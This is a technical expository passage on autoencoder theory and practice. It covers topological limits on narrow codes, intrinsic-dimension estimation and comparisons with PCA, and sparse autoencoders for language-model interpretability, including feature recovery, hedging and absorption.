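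Suppose the data form a smooth surface that varies locally in *m* independent directions, such as the circle (*m* = 1) or a sphere (*m* = 2). Chen and Fuge (2024), in *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume*, cite Whitney's embedding theorem, which guarantees that such a surface has an embedding in 2*m* dimensions. A code of width 2*m* is therefore always enough in principle, however large the input dimension *d* is. So if the narrowest exact code for some smooth data has 100 latents, *m* is at least 50.

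If *n* is smaller than *m*, no patch of the data can be reconstructed exactly. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that every patch, however small, has a positive lower bound on the worst-case error of any continuous encoder and decoder. The proof uses the circle argument again. The patch contains a small *n*-dimensional sphere, and by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem any continuous code of width *n* gives two opposite points of that sphere the same value.

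If *n* equals *m*, exact reconstruction is possible on almost all of the data. For example, a sphere can be embedded in the plane only after a point is removed, so a flat map of the Earth can be faithful everywhere except around that point. Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, prove that any surface can be cut open in this way, with the lost part arbitrarily small and the rest still connected. The average squared error can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero. The cut can avoid any finite set of training points, so a low training error does not rule out a cut elsewhere.

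The worst-case error remains if the surface closes up on itself, as a circle or sphere does. This error is at least the *reach* of the data, which is the largest distance *r* such that every point closer than *r* to the data has a single nearest data point. The unit circle has reach 1 because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A small dent in the circle makes the reach tiny but hardly changes the true worst-case error. Kvalheim and Sontag give a corrected bound for such cases. A line segment does not close up, so an autoencoder can reconstruct it perfectly from one number.

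An autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck, trained on two linked circles in three-dimensional space, cut each circle at one point and laid the two pieces along the number line. Reconstruction errors were small except near the two cuts. Other runs gave different results, and in one the network cut the circles into more pieces than necessary.

Making the torn region small requires a steep function. On the circle with a 1% return arc, the encoder changes 99 times as fast on the arc as elsewhere. Kvalheim and Sontag note that a limit on steepness gives a minimum size for the bad region. This also gives a lower bound on the average error. If the combined encoder and decoder stretches distances by at most a factor *L*, the error changes by at most *L* + 1 per unit of distance. Some point has an error of at least *r*, so all data points within *r*/(2(*L* + 1)) of that point have an error of at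 least *r*/2. For the unit circle, these points make up at least one part in 2π(*L* + 1) of the data. The lower bound on the average error is small when *L* is large, but it is above zero for any network with bounded weights.

### The example of rotations

Two data sets can have the same local dimension and still need codes of different widths. Consider SO(3), the set of rotations of three-dimensional space. A rotation has three degrees of freedom and can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, so *m* = 3 and *d* = 9.

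A continuous encoder needs at least five numbers to encode every 3D rotation without loss, because SO(3), the space of these rotations, can be embedded in five dimensions but not in three or four. The usual four-number description, the *quaternion*, fails because a continuous encoder would have to give the same rotation two different codes. When an object turns through 360°, its rotation matrix returns to its starting value, but a quaternion that changes continuously ends at minus its starting value.

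De Haan and Falorsi (2018), in *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding*, analyse four candidate codes and find that only one works, a pair of three-dimensional vectors. The decoder scales the first vector to length one, subtracts from the second its component along the first, and scales the remainder to length one. The results are the first two columns of a rotation matrix, and their cross product is the third.

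For rotations drawn uniformly at random, the nine matrix entries are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so PCA with six components leaves 3/9, or 33%, of the variance unexplained, while the six-number code leaves none. The code's encoder only copies the first two columns of the matrix, which is a linear operation, so the whole improvement comes from the decoder.

Batson and colleagues trained autoencoders on random rotations at widths 3, 4 and 5 and got similar losses at all three. For comparison they used SU(2), a set with the same local structure that forms a three-dimensional sphere, written as eight numbers. There the loss at width 4 approached zero and was orders of magnitude below the loss for rotations. (PCA would also manage SU(2) at width 4, because the eight numbers are linear functions of four.)

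Topology explains the failure on rotations at widths 3 and 4, but at width 5 a perfect code exists and training did not find it. Training also missed valid codes for simpler shapes. A knotted circle in three dimensions can be embedded in the plane, but a network of width 2 got stuck with a code that crosses itself. On a torus in four dimensions, networks of width 3 occasionally found the doughnut shape but more often flattened one of its two circles. For the knot, an extra loss term that pulled the code towards a plain circle largely fixed the problem, but choosing that term requires knowing the right shape in advance.

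### Why one number is not enough in practice

Without any restriction on the encoder and decoder, a single real number could hold a whole activation. For example, the encoder can combine 0.123 and 0.456 into 0.142536 by interleaving their digits, and the decoder can separate them again. With unlimited digits, this works for thousands of coordinates. However, the encoder and decoder are discontinuous, because nearby numbers such as 0.1999 and 0.2000 can have completely different digits.

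Continuity rules out a perfect copy of this kind, but the average error can still be arbitrarily small. For example, an encoder can divide a square into small cells, number them along a path through neighbouring cells, and output the number of the cell that contains the input. The decoder then outputs the centre of that cell. The encoder can be made continuous by having the code change gradually from one number to another within thin strips along the cell borders. As the cells get smaller and the strips thinner, the average error goes to zero, even though the code has one number and the data have two dimensions. This is consistent with Kvalheim and Sontag's result for codes narrower than *m*, which concerns the largest error in each patch.

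Such a code is impractical because it needs a very steep decoder and very high precision. A ten-dimensional cube with 10 cells along each side has 10 billion cells, more than the number of values a 32-bit number can take. If the code runs from 0 to 1, the decoder's output has to move a tenth of the cube's side whenever the code changes by one ten-billionth, which is a slope of a billion. Gradient descent can't realistically find such a function, since almost any small change to the weights would scramble the output. When Batson and colleagues gave an autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck points from an ordinary sphere, it reconstructed them badly except along one curve.

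Some methods limit the steepness of the decoder on purpose. Chen and Fuge start with more latents than necessary and penalise the product of their standard deviations, which encourages the encoder to flatten some latents to almost nothing. By itself this would fail, because the encoder could shrink every latent and the decoder could scale them all up again. Chen and Fuge therefore cap the decoder's *Lipschitz constant* *K*, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. Replacing a set of latents by their means then adds at most

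$$K\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

to the reconstruction error, where the $\sigma_i$ are the standard deviations of those latents. A latent that barely varies is then safe to remove. For a linear autoencoder with *K* = 1, the method gives the principal components, so it extends PCA's ordering of directions to curved data.

### Two theoretical results from 2026

The topological theorems concern what an encoder and decoder could do, but do not establish what finite networks learn. *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* (Das, Esser and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for a code of width 1, with one hidden layer of *N* units in the encoder and another in the decoder. Its *mean-field* analysis replaces the individual hidden units with a continuous distribution and describes how training changes that distribution. This is harder than for an ordinary network with one hidden layer,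 because any change to the encoder alters the input of every unit in the decoder.

Over a fixed training time, the loss of the finite network stays close to the loss of the infinitely wide one, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, apart from logarithmic factors. The constant in this bound grows extremely fast with the training time, so it is informative only for short runs. The result for the best achievable loss is more useful. There the gap is at most

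$$\frac{3M^4+M^2}{2N}+\frac{M^4}{N^2},$$

where *M* bounds the data, the contributions of the hidden units and their derivatives. For *M* = 1 and *N* = 1,000 this is about 0.002, measured in half the mean squared error. Beyond a moderate size, then, wider hidden layers can improve the reconstruction very little, and the limit lies elsewhere.

Das and colleagues do not calculate the loss that remains at infinite *N*. Their assumptions keep the weights bounded, which also limits how steep the encoder and decoder can be. For the circle, the calculation above then implies that some average error would remain even with infinitely many hidden units. Das and colleagues prove their results only for a bottleneck width of 1, but they outline an extension to any fixed width.

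In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) ask whether autoencoders learn to use nonlinearity to find structure absent from the covariance matrix. Their data are Gaussian noise plus signals along two hidden directions, *u* and *v*. The data vary more along *u* than along other directions, so PCA can find it, but a rescaling makes the variance along *v* equal to that of the noise, which hides *v* from PCA.

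The two signals are uncorrelated but dependent. In the main example, the signal along *u* is a standard Gaussian variable λ. The signal along *v* is positive if |λ| is larger than about 0.67 and negative otherwise. λ therefore determines the signal along *v*, but the correlation is zero because λ and −λ give the same value of that signal.

The autoencoder has one latent and the same weight vector *w* in the encoder and the decoder. Up to scaling, its output is

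$$\hat x = w\,\sigma(w\cdot x).$$

If σ is the identity, *w* lines up with *u* and learns nothing about *v*. With a ReLU and enough training data, *w* lines up partly with both. With tanh, *w* lines up only with *u* in this example, though the theory predicts that *w* would line up with *v* under a different kind of dependence.

The linear autoencoder nevertheless has the lower reconstruction error on both training and test data. This follows from the argument for linear decoders, since the output lies on the line through *w* whatever σ is, and the linear autoencoder outputs the closest point on that line. Conde Mendes and colleagues then used the learned *w* to predict on which side of zero a data point lies along *v*. The linear version performed at chance, and the ReLU version did much better. ReLU had a higher test loss than its smoother variant ELU, but made better predictions when there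 was plenty of data.

Choosing an autoencoder by its test loss would therefore pick the wrong one for this task. But the task was built around *v*. If the label depended on *u* instead, the linear autoencoder would be hard to beat, since it also needs less data to find *u*. The model has a single latent and a linear decoder, so it leaves out the advantage that a nonlinear decoder has on the circle. It shows only that nonlinearity in the encoder can change which directions training finds even when it cannot improve the reconstruction.

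### Measuring intrinsic dimension

How much a nonlinear bottleneck could gain on real activations depends on their *intrinsic dimension* *m*, the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. A common way to measure it is the *two-nearest-neighbour estimator* (Facco et al., 2017), which uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each data point to its closest and second-closest neighbours.

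Suppose that the data have roughly constant density around a point, out to the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside an *m*-dimensional ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as the *m*-th power of its radius, so the chance that the first neighbour is closer than $r_2/t$ is $t^{-m}$. With $\mu=r_2/r_1$, this gives

$$P(\mu>t)=t^{-m},\qquad \hat m=\frac{1}{\text{average of }\ln\mu}.$$

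If the second neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than the first, the estimate is around 10, and if it is about 2% farther, the estimate is around 50. The method's main advantage is that the density cancels out, so the density can vary widely between regions as long as it is nearly constant within each small neighbourhood.

Several things can bias the estimate:

- **Noise** spreads points in all *d* directions. If the nearest neighbours are so close that noise dominates their distances, the estimate is too high. Researchers check for this by repeating the measurement on random subsets, in which neighbours are farther apart.
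- **Too few points** usually make the estimate too low when *m* is large. Halving the distance between neighbours takes $2^m$ times as much data, which is about a quadrillion times as much for *m* = 50. The neighbours are therefore never really close, and the assumption of constant density fails.
- **Near-duplicates**, such as the same word in almost the same context, make $r_1$ tiny and μ huge, which lowers the estimate. Exact duplicates make μ infinite or undefined.
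- **Mixtures** of regions with different dimensions produce a kind of average that favours the low ones. If half the points lie in 5-dimensional regions and half in 50-dimensional ones, the average of ln μ is (0.2 + 0.02)/2 = 0.11, and the estimate is 9.

An autoencoder can also be used to measure the dimension of the data. In *PCAE*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train one whose latents are ordered by variance, then count how many are needed to reach a threshold such as 99% of the total variance. The variances are meaningful only if the encoder preserves distances measured along the data surface, so the training loss includes a term for this. No encoder can preserve these distances exactly for a closed shape such as a circle. Two opposite points on a circle have two points halfway between them, one along each arc. Preserving distances would put both halfway points at the midpoint between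 the opposite points' codes, giving them the same code even though they are far apart. The method is therefore only approximate on such data. Zhan and colleagues test it on images.

Even a correct estimate of *m* does not determine the width of an exact code because, as Batson and colleagues point out, local estimates do not capture the global shape. An exact code needs two numbers for the circle (*m* = 1) and five for SO(3) (*m* = 3).

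Intrinsic dimension also doesn't measure how sharply the data curve. For example, the closed curve in 2,000 dimensions with coordinates cos *kt* and sin *kt* for *k* = 1 to 1000 has intrinsic dimension 1, and the two numbers cos *t* and sin *t* determine every point on it. All 2,000 eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are equal, so PCA with two components leaves 99.9% of the variance unexplained. A nonlinear decoder could in principle reconstruct every point exactly from those two numbers, but an error of 0.001 radians in the encoded angle would leave 32% of the variance unexplained. Low intrinsic dimension is therefore only a rough sign that a narrow code will work well.

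### Intrinsic dimension across layers

In transformers, the estimated intrinsic dimension typically rises over the early layers, peaks and then falls. Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in transformers trained on protein sequences or images, using the two-nearest-neighbour estimator. After the fall, the dimension stayed roughly constant in the protein models and rose to a second, lower peak in the image models. Cheng and colleagues (2024) reported a peak in the intermediate layers of several large language models, using a version of the estimator that also uses more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

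Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of language-model activations are in the tens, though the activations have thousands of coordinates. By contrast, PCA often needs a thousand components or more to explain 90% of the variance. If the activations formed a smooth surface of dimension *m* = 50, Whitney's theorem would guarantee an exact continuous code with 100 latents.

An autoencoder of width 100 probably would not come close to that, for three reasons. The shortage of data biases high estimates of dimension downwards, so the true dimension may be larger. These studies also represent each input by a single vector, either an average over its tokens or the activation at the last one, whereas an autoencoder of activations has to reconstruct the vectors of all kinds of tokens. Finally, like the curve in 2,000 dimensions, the surface may bend so sharply that no decoder could be trained to reproduce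 it.

The rise and fall across layers is more reliable than the absolute values, because many of the biases affect neighbouring layers in similar ways. This pattern suggests that a narrow nonlinear code should reconstruct activations least accurately in the layers around the peak. The PCA counts, by contrast, follow no single pattern across layers.

### Nonlinear bottlenecks against PCA on real data

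The direct test would be to train an undercomplete nonlinear autoencoder on activations and compare it with PCA at the same width on the same held-out tokens. Few published experiments do this for language models. Most autoencoders of activations have a linear decoder, probably because researchers want directions they can name and add to the network's activations, which a nonlinear decoder does not provide.

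Comparisons of nonlinear autoencoders with PCA are common in fluid dynamics and give some idea of what to expect for network activations. Pissarski, Murcia Leon and Andersen (2026), in *A Priori Estimation of the Non-Linear Compression Potential*, review studies of simulated and measured flows, in which each data point is a snapshot of the velocity field. Nonlinear autoencoders clearly beat PCA on flows that shed vortices periodically. For turbulence with a broad range of scales, such as flow through a channel, conventional autoencoders were only marginally better. A periodic flow repeats the same states, so its snapshots lie near a closed curve, much like the circle. Broad-scale turbulence has many more degrees of freedom, and a narrow code, linear or nonlinear, misses most of them.

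It is unclear whether activations are more like the periodic flows or turbulence. Their intrinsic dimension seems to be far below *d*, as in the periodic flows, but their variance is spread over hundreds or thousands of directions, as in turbulence.

Comparing a nonlinear autoencoder fairly with PCA also takes considerable effort. PCA has no settings to tune, while Pissarski and colleagues searched 200 combinations of architecture and training settings before choosing their autoencoder. If a nonlinear autoencoder failed to beat PCA on activations, poor training would be an obvious possible cause, especially since Batson and colleagues' networks failed to find perfect codes for data with only three degrees of freedom.

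Pissarski and colleagues propose a check that takes less compute, the *local tangent residual*, which estimates without training a network how much a nonlinear code could gain, using the local geometry of the data. It reproduced the main trends in autoencoder performance on the three flows they tested, which were two periodic flows and the wake of a wind turbine. It should also apply to activations, although close neighbours are harder to find when the intrinsic dimension is high.

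Even if the nonlinear autoencoder clearly outperformed PCA, the data might not be curved. Suppose that each activation is a sum of 50 directions from a fixed set of 16,000, with varying strengths. Each activation can vary locally in only 50 ways, so the data have an intrinsic dimension of 50, but as a whole they may fill all the dimensions of the activation space, and PCA would then reconstruct them poorly from a narrow code. A nonlinear decoder could do better with a code of the same width by using the low intrinsic dimension. Yet the data consist of many flat pieces, and a linear decoder can reconstruct them exactly if the code has a latent for each of the 16,000 directions and uses only 50 at a time.

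## Codes wider than the input

A dictionary of 16,000 directions is several times wider than the activations of most models discussed so far. The PCA bound is zero at such widths, so sparsity limits how accurate the reconstruction can be.

### Exact copies once *n* reaches *d*

When *n* = *d*, a linear code can simply give each coordinate its own latent. ReLU latents cannot be negative, so they need two per coordinate, one for the positive part and one for the negative:

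$$x_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A coordinate of −3 becomes the pair (0, 3), and the decoder subtracts the second number from the first. This takes 2*d* latents, of which at most *d* are active for any activation. (If the activations are bounded, *d* ReLU latents are enough. A large encoder bias keeps them all positive, and the decoder's constant vector subtracts it again.)

Such a code only lists the original coordinates, so it is no easier to interpret. Requiring few active latents rules it out but reintroduces reconstruction error. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained autoencoders of different widths on GPT-2 Small, where *d* = 768. The narrowest had 768 latents, enough for an exact linear copy, but only 35 were active on average, and its mean squared error was 2.72. With 49,152 latents and an average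 of 42 active, the error was 1.21. Extra width still reduces the error at a given sparsity because more directions are available for reconstructing each input.

### Many flat pieces instead of one

If *k* latents are active, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of *k* fixed directions plus a constant, so it lies in a flat piece of space with at most *k* dimensions. Each choice of latents gives a different piece, and the reachable outputs are the union of these pieces. With 16,000 latents and *k* = 50, there are more than 10<sup>145</sup> possible choices. PCA with *k* components uses a single *k*-dimensional subspace for all activations.

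This helps a lot on the unit circle, where PCA with one component leaves half the variance unexplained. If the code uses ReLU latents with evenly spaced directions and only one can be active at a time, each piece is a ray from the centre. Four rays leave 18% of the variance unexplained, and 20 rays leave 0.8%, because every point is then within 9° of a ray. Low error does not prove that the data consist of discrete directions, because a wide sparse code can also approximate curved data, such as this circle, with many flat pieces.

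At the extremes of *k*, the code stops being informative:

- **When *k* is close to *d***, almost any dictionary works. Any *d* linearly independent directions, including random ones, can reproduce every activation if their weights may be negative (ReLU latents also need the opposite directions).
- **When *k* = 1 and *n* is unlimited**, the code can simply list every possible point, as in the extreme case from Gao and colleagues. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that k-means clustering is sparse coding of this kind. It labels each activation with its nearest cluster and does not break it into parts.

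The second extreme also requires a huge number of latents. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a sphere in 50 dimensions, and the autoencoder must reconstruct each point from a single latent, with a squared error of at most 25% of the point's squared length. Every point must then be within 30° of some decoder direction, which takes at least 2<sup>50</sup> latents, about a quadrillion.

### When a sparse code can be recovered

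Suppose that an activation really is a sum of *k* directions from a known dictionary of *n*. Finding the code means solving *d* equations in *n* unknowns, and if *n* > *d*, infinitely many codes give the same activation. *Compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, gives conditions under which only one of these codes is sparse and an efficient algorithm can find it. The number of dimensions has to be of order

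$$d\;\gtrsim\;k\,\ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

For *d* = 2,304, *n* = 16,384 and *k* = 50, the right-hand side is 50 × ln(328) ≈ 290, far below 2,304. Doubling the number of directions adds only 50 × ln 2 ≈ 35. Even a million directions with 100 active would give about 920. The formula omits a constant that depends on how well the recovery must tolerate noise, so it gives a rough scale, not a sharp threshold.

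The dictionary also has to satisfy a condition, the *restricted isometry property*. For some small δ, the decoder must roughly preserve the length of every vector *z* with at most 2*k* nonzero entries:

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2\;\le\;\|W_{\text{dec}}\,z\|^2\;\le\;(1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2 .$$

The number 2*k* appears because the difference between two codes with *k* active latents each has at most 2*k* nonzero entries, so the property ensures that clearly different codes produce clearly different activations. *Explicit Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* (Mixon, 2014) cites a guarantee of stable recovery for δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Random dictionaries satisfy the property with high probability once *d* is of order *k* log(*n*/*k*), and Mixon notes that this bound is essentially tight.

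Learned dictionaries are not random, and related features may well have similar directions. If two directions of length 1 have cosine *c*, the code with 1 on one and −1 on the other has squared length 2, but the decoder turns it into a vector of squared length 2(1 − *c*). So δ is at least *c*, and a single pair with a cosine above 0.41 voids the guarantee. Recovery may still work for most activations, since only codes that involve the pair are in doubt. The property is also hard to check for a given dictionary. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008) describes the general problem as NP-complete, which in practice rules out an exact check on a large dictionary. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries that make the codes recoverable.

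### A good copy with the wrong features

An autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary, and it can reconstruct activations well with the wrong one. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the three coordinate axes and the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the network builds the activation (4, 3, 0) from two features along the first two axes, with strengths 4 and 3. A single latent for the fourth direction, at strength 5, reproduces this activation exactly. The sparsest code therefore has zero error but contains neither feature.

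*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that neither superposition nor sparsity guarantees a unique dictionary. Proofs of recovery need further assumptions. For example, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a result by Cui and colleagues for extremely sparse features whose directions have no positive dot products with one another.

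Researchers can measure recovery directly on synthetic data, where they know the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder the correct width and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch, found 3 of the 3,200 features, counting matches with cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

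For these settings, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about 101, almost exactly the number of dimensions, so the problem is hard by the standards of compressed sensing. But TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so the other three types must have failed because of how they were trained.

Korznikov and colleagues also let feature frequencies vary widely, as they seem to in language models. All four types of autoencoder then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, so training only weakly favors learning it, even when a latent is available.

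Recovery also gets harder as more features are active at once. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that, in tests with 1,000 known features, TopK training recovered 93 to 94% of them at *k* = 64 and 87% at *k* = 128.

### The amortisation gap

Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder may produce a poor code. The classical approach, *sparse coding*, finds the code for each activation by a separate iterative search. A sparse autoencoder instead uses one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, which is much faster. The *amortisation gap* is the loss of quality relative to the best sparse code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

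The difficulty comes from overlap between feature directions. Suppose two features have directions with cosine 0.2, and both are active at strength 1. An encoder that takes dot products with these directions gets 1.2 for each. It could correct this by using slightly different directions, but it can correct every feature at once only if the feature directions are linearly independent, which is impossible with more than *d* features.

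O'Neill and colleagues prove this for ReLU encoders when at least two features can be active together. Let *M* be the encoder matrix times the dictionary matrix, so that $M_{ij}$ is the effect of feature *j* on latent *i* before the ReLU. When feature *i* is active alone at strength 1, latent *i* must equal 1, so $M_{ii}=1$. When feature *j* is active as well, latent *i* must still equal 1, so $M_{ij}=0$. This holds for every pair, so *M* is the *n* × *n* identity matrix, which has rank *n*. But *M* maps features to latents through the *d*-dimensional activation, so its rank is at most *d*, which is a contradiction if *n* > *d*.

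The theorem is about recovering every possible sparse code exactly. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a one-layer encoder can still identify the active features with high probability on typical data, as earlier work had shown under stronger assumptions. The size of the gap in practice therefore has to be measured.

In the main synthetic test, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active, the encoders with a hidden layer matched the true codes nearly 10% better than the one-layer encoder when both had the true dictionary. Searching for each activation's code, starting from the one-layer encoder's code, did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10%. In a larger test of the encoders alone, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, the gap between the encoders with a hidden layer and the one-layer encoder was slightly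 wider.

They then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2:

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Average active latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Iterative search, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict, from a written explanation, which tokens activate a latent. The encoder with a hidden layer had lower error with fewer active latents, and its latents were easier to explain. The iterative search had higher error but used about half as many latents, and O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised it for this scale. Each encoder was trained with its own dictionary, so the differences are not purely amortisation gaps.

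A better search can also make the features worse. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. They trained dictionaries of only 4,096 latents, since real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than a language model has features. One of their encoders used *matching pursuit*, which picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for *k* steps. It reconstructed the activations best of all the types tested but recovered the features poorly. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, it explained more variance but recovered the features less well, while the other types explained less variance.

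Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features. O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite in their synthetic tests, and dictionary width may explain the difference. The main tests by O'Neill and colleagues allowed a latent for every feature, so a better search could find the right ones. If three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, a better search may just find better combinations of the wrong directions.

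### Too few latents: omission and hedging

A dictionary with fewer latents than the data have features must omit some features or combine them. Leask and colleagues give an example of omission using two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. The larger dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the closest directions in the smaller one have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's error rose by only half as much.

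*Feature hedging* is the merging of correlated features into one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study it with a single latent and two perpendicular features of length 1. In one of their examples, a "parent" feature occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with its "child" in another 10%. The child never occurs alone. A latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child entirely, for a mean squared error of 0.10. Tilting it 17° towards the child reduces the error to 0.07, because the larger error when both are present shrinks by more than the error on the parent alone grows. The lowest error therefore requires a latent that represents neither feature cleanly. (With one latent and no constant vector, this best direction is what PCA would find without subtracting the mean.)

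They also trained single-latent autoencoders with other relationships between the two features:

- **Independent features** did not mix. The latent learned the more common feature, and the decoder's constant vector absorbed the average contribution of the other.
- **Positively correlated features** mixed unless the sparsity penalty was strong and the correlation weak. Mixing makes the latent fire slightly more often, so the penalty discourages it.
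- **Negatively correlated features** also mixed, but with a minus sign. A stronger penalty did not help, because the negative component does not make the latent fire more often.

Hedging can be detected in language models, where the true features are unknown, by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a new one's feature, its decoder direction should move away from that feature. The test compares this movement with the movement in a copy trained without the extra latents, and subtracts the amount expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 latents and below. It fell as the dictionary widened but had not reached zero at 65,536 latents.

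In a separate test, they added a single latent, which responded to style sheet links in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links and elsewhere.

### Absorption and splitting

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but brings a different problem, called *feature absorption*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with four latents on four known features. When the features were independent, it recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that one feature (the child), present in 5% of activations, occurred only together with another (the parent), present in 25%. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent took on both features' directions.

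Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favors absorption because it is sparser. The correct code uses 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 latents per activation for the two features, while absorption uses 0.25. Absorption also gives the two latents' directions a cosine of about 0.71, well above the 0.41 at which the compressed-sensing guarantee fails.

The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. One public dictionary has a latent that fires on most tokens starting with "s", but on "short" a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for words starting with "s", but it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent normally does, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Deleting the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's tendency to give the right first letter. When the researchers first removed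 the latent's component along the "s" direction, deleting the latent had no significant effect, so that component had caused the drop. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

Absorption and hedging both occur when one feature implies another, but they differ in most other ways:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
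| Incentive | lower reconstruction error | fewer active latents |
| Features with their own latent | one of the two | both |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | roughly the same in both | parent's encoder gets a gap; child's decoder takes on the parent's direction |
| Relationship needed | any correlation | one feature implies the other |
| Wider dictionary | less of it | more of it |

In *feature splitting*, a milder change, several specific latents replace a general one. For example, a dictionary may have separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l". This may not matter much for interpretation, since both latents are easy to recognise, but it uses width without adding a new feature.

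Leask and colleagues measured how much of a wide dictionary is new by *stitching*, or moving its latents into a narrower one. If reconstruction error falls, the latent is "novel", meaning it carries information the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already there and should replace the corresponding latents rather than be added to them. Latents whose cosine with every direction in the narrow dictionary was below 0.7 mostly reduced the error. At this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary. Adding novel latents increased the number active per token, while swapping in the others tended to decrease it.

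Some of the swapped latents resembled several narrow ones, which suggests that they were combinations. Suppose the data contain three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. The wider dictionary is sparser but no longer represents colour and shape separately.

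To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent dictionary. With 2,304 latents, about four active at a time, it explained 55% of the variance among those directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, German and words starting with "E". The unexplained 45% means that many directions are not just sums of a few simpler ones, but a wider dictionary still does more than add missing features to a fixed list.

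### Nested dictionaries

A *Matryoshka* autoencoder is designed to keep general features intact as the dictionary widens. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Training minimised the sum of the errors at these four widths and for the full dictionary. If a general latent in the first group leaves a gap for a specific latent in a later group to fill, the error at the smaller widths rises, so training penalises absorption.

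With 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. On average, one latent per first letter was enough, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. Training took about 50% longer. Explained variance was 70% instead of 72%, so reconstruction error alone would slightly favor the ordinary dictionary.

But the inner groups are narrow dictionaries, so hedging affects them more. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving them less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues got the best results on several measures by giving each group three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. But a single set of weights cannot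 always balance the two effects for every pair of features.

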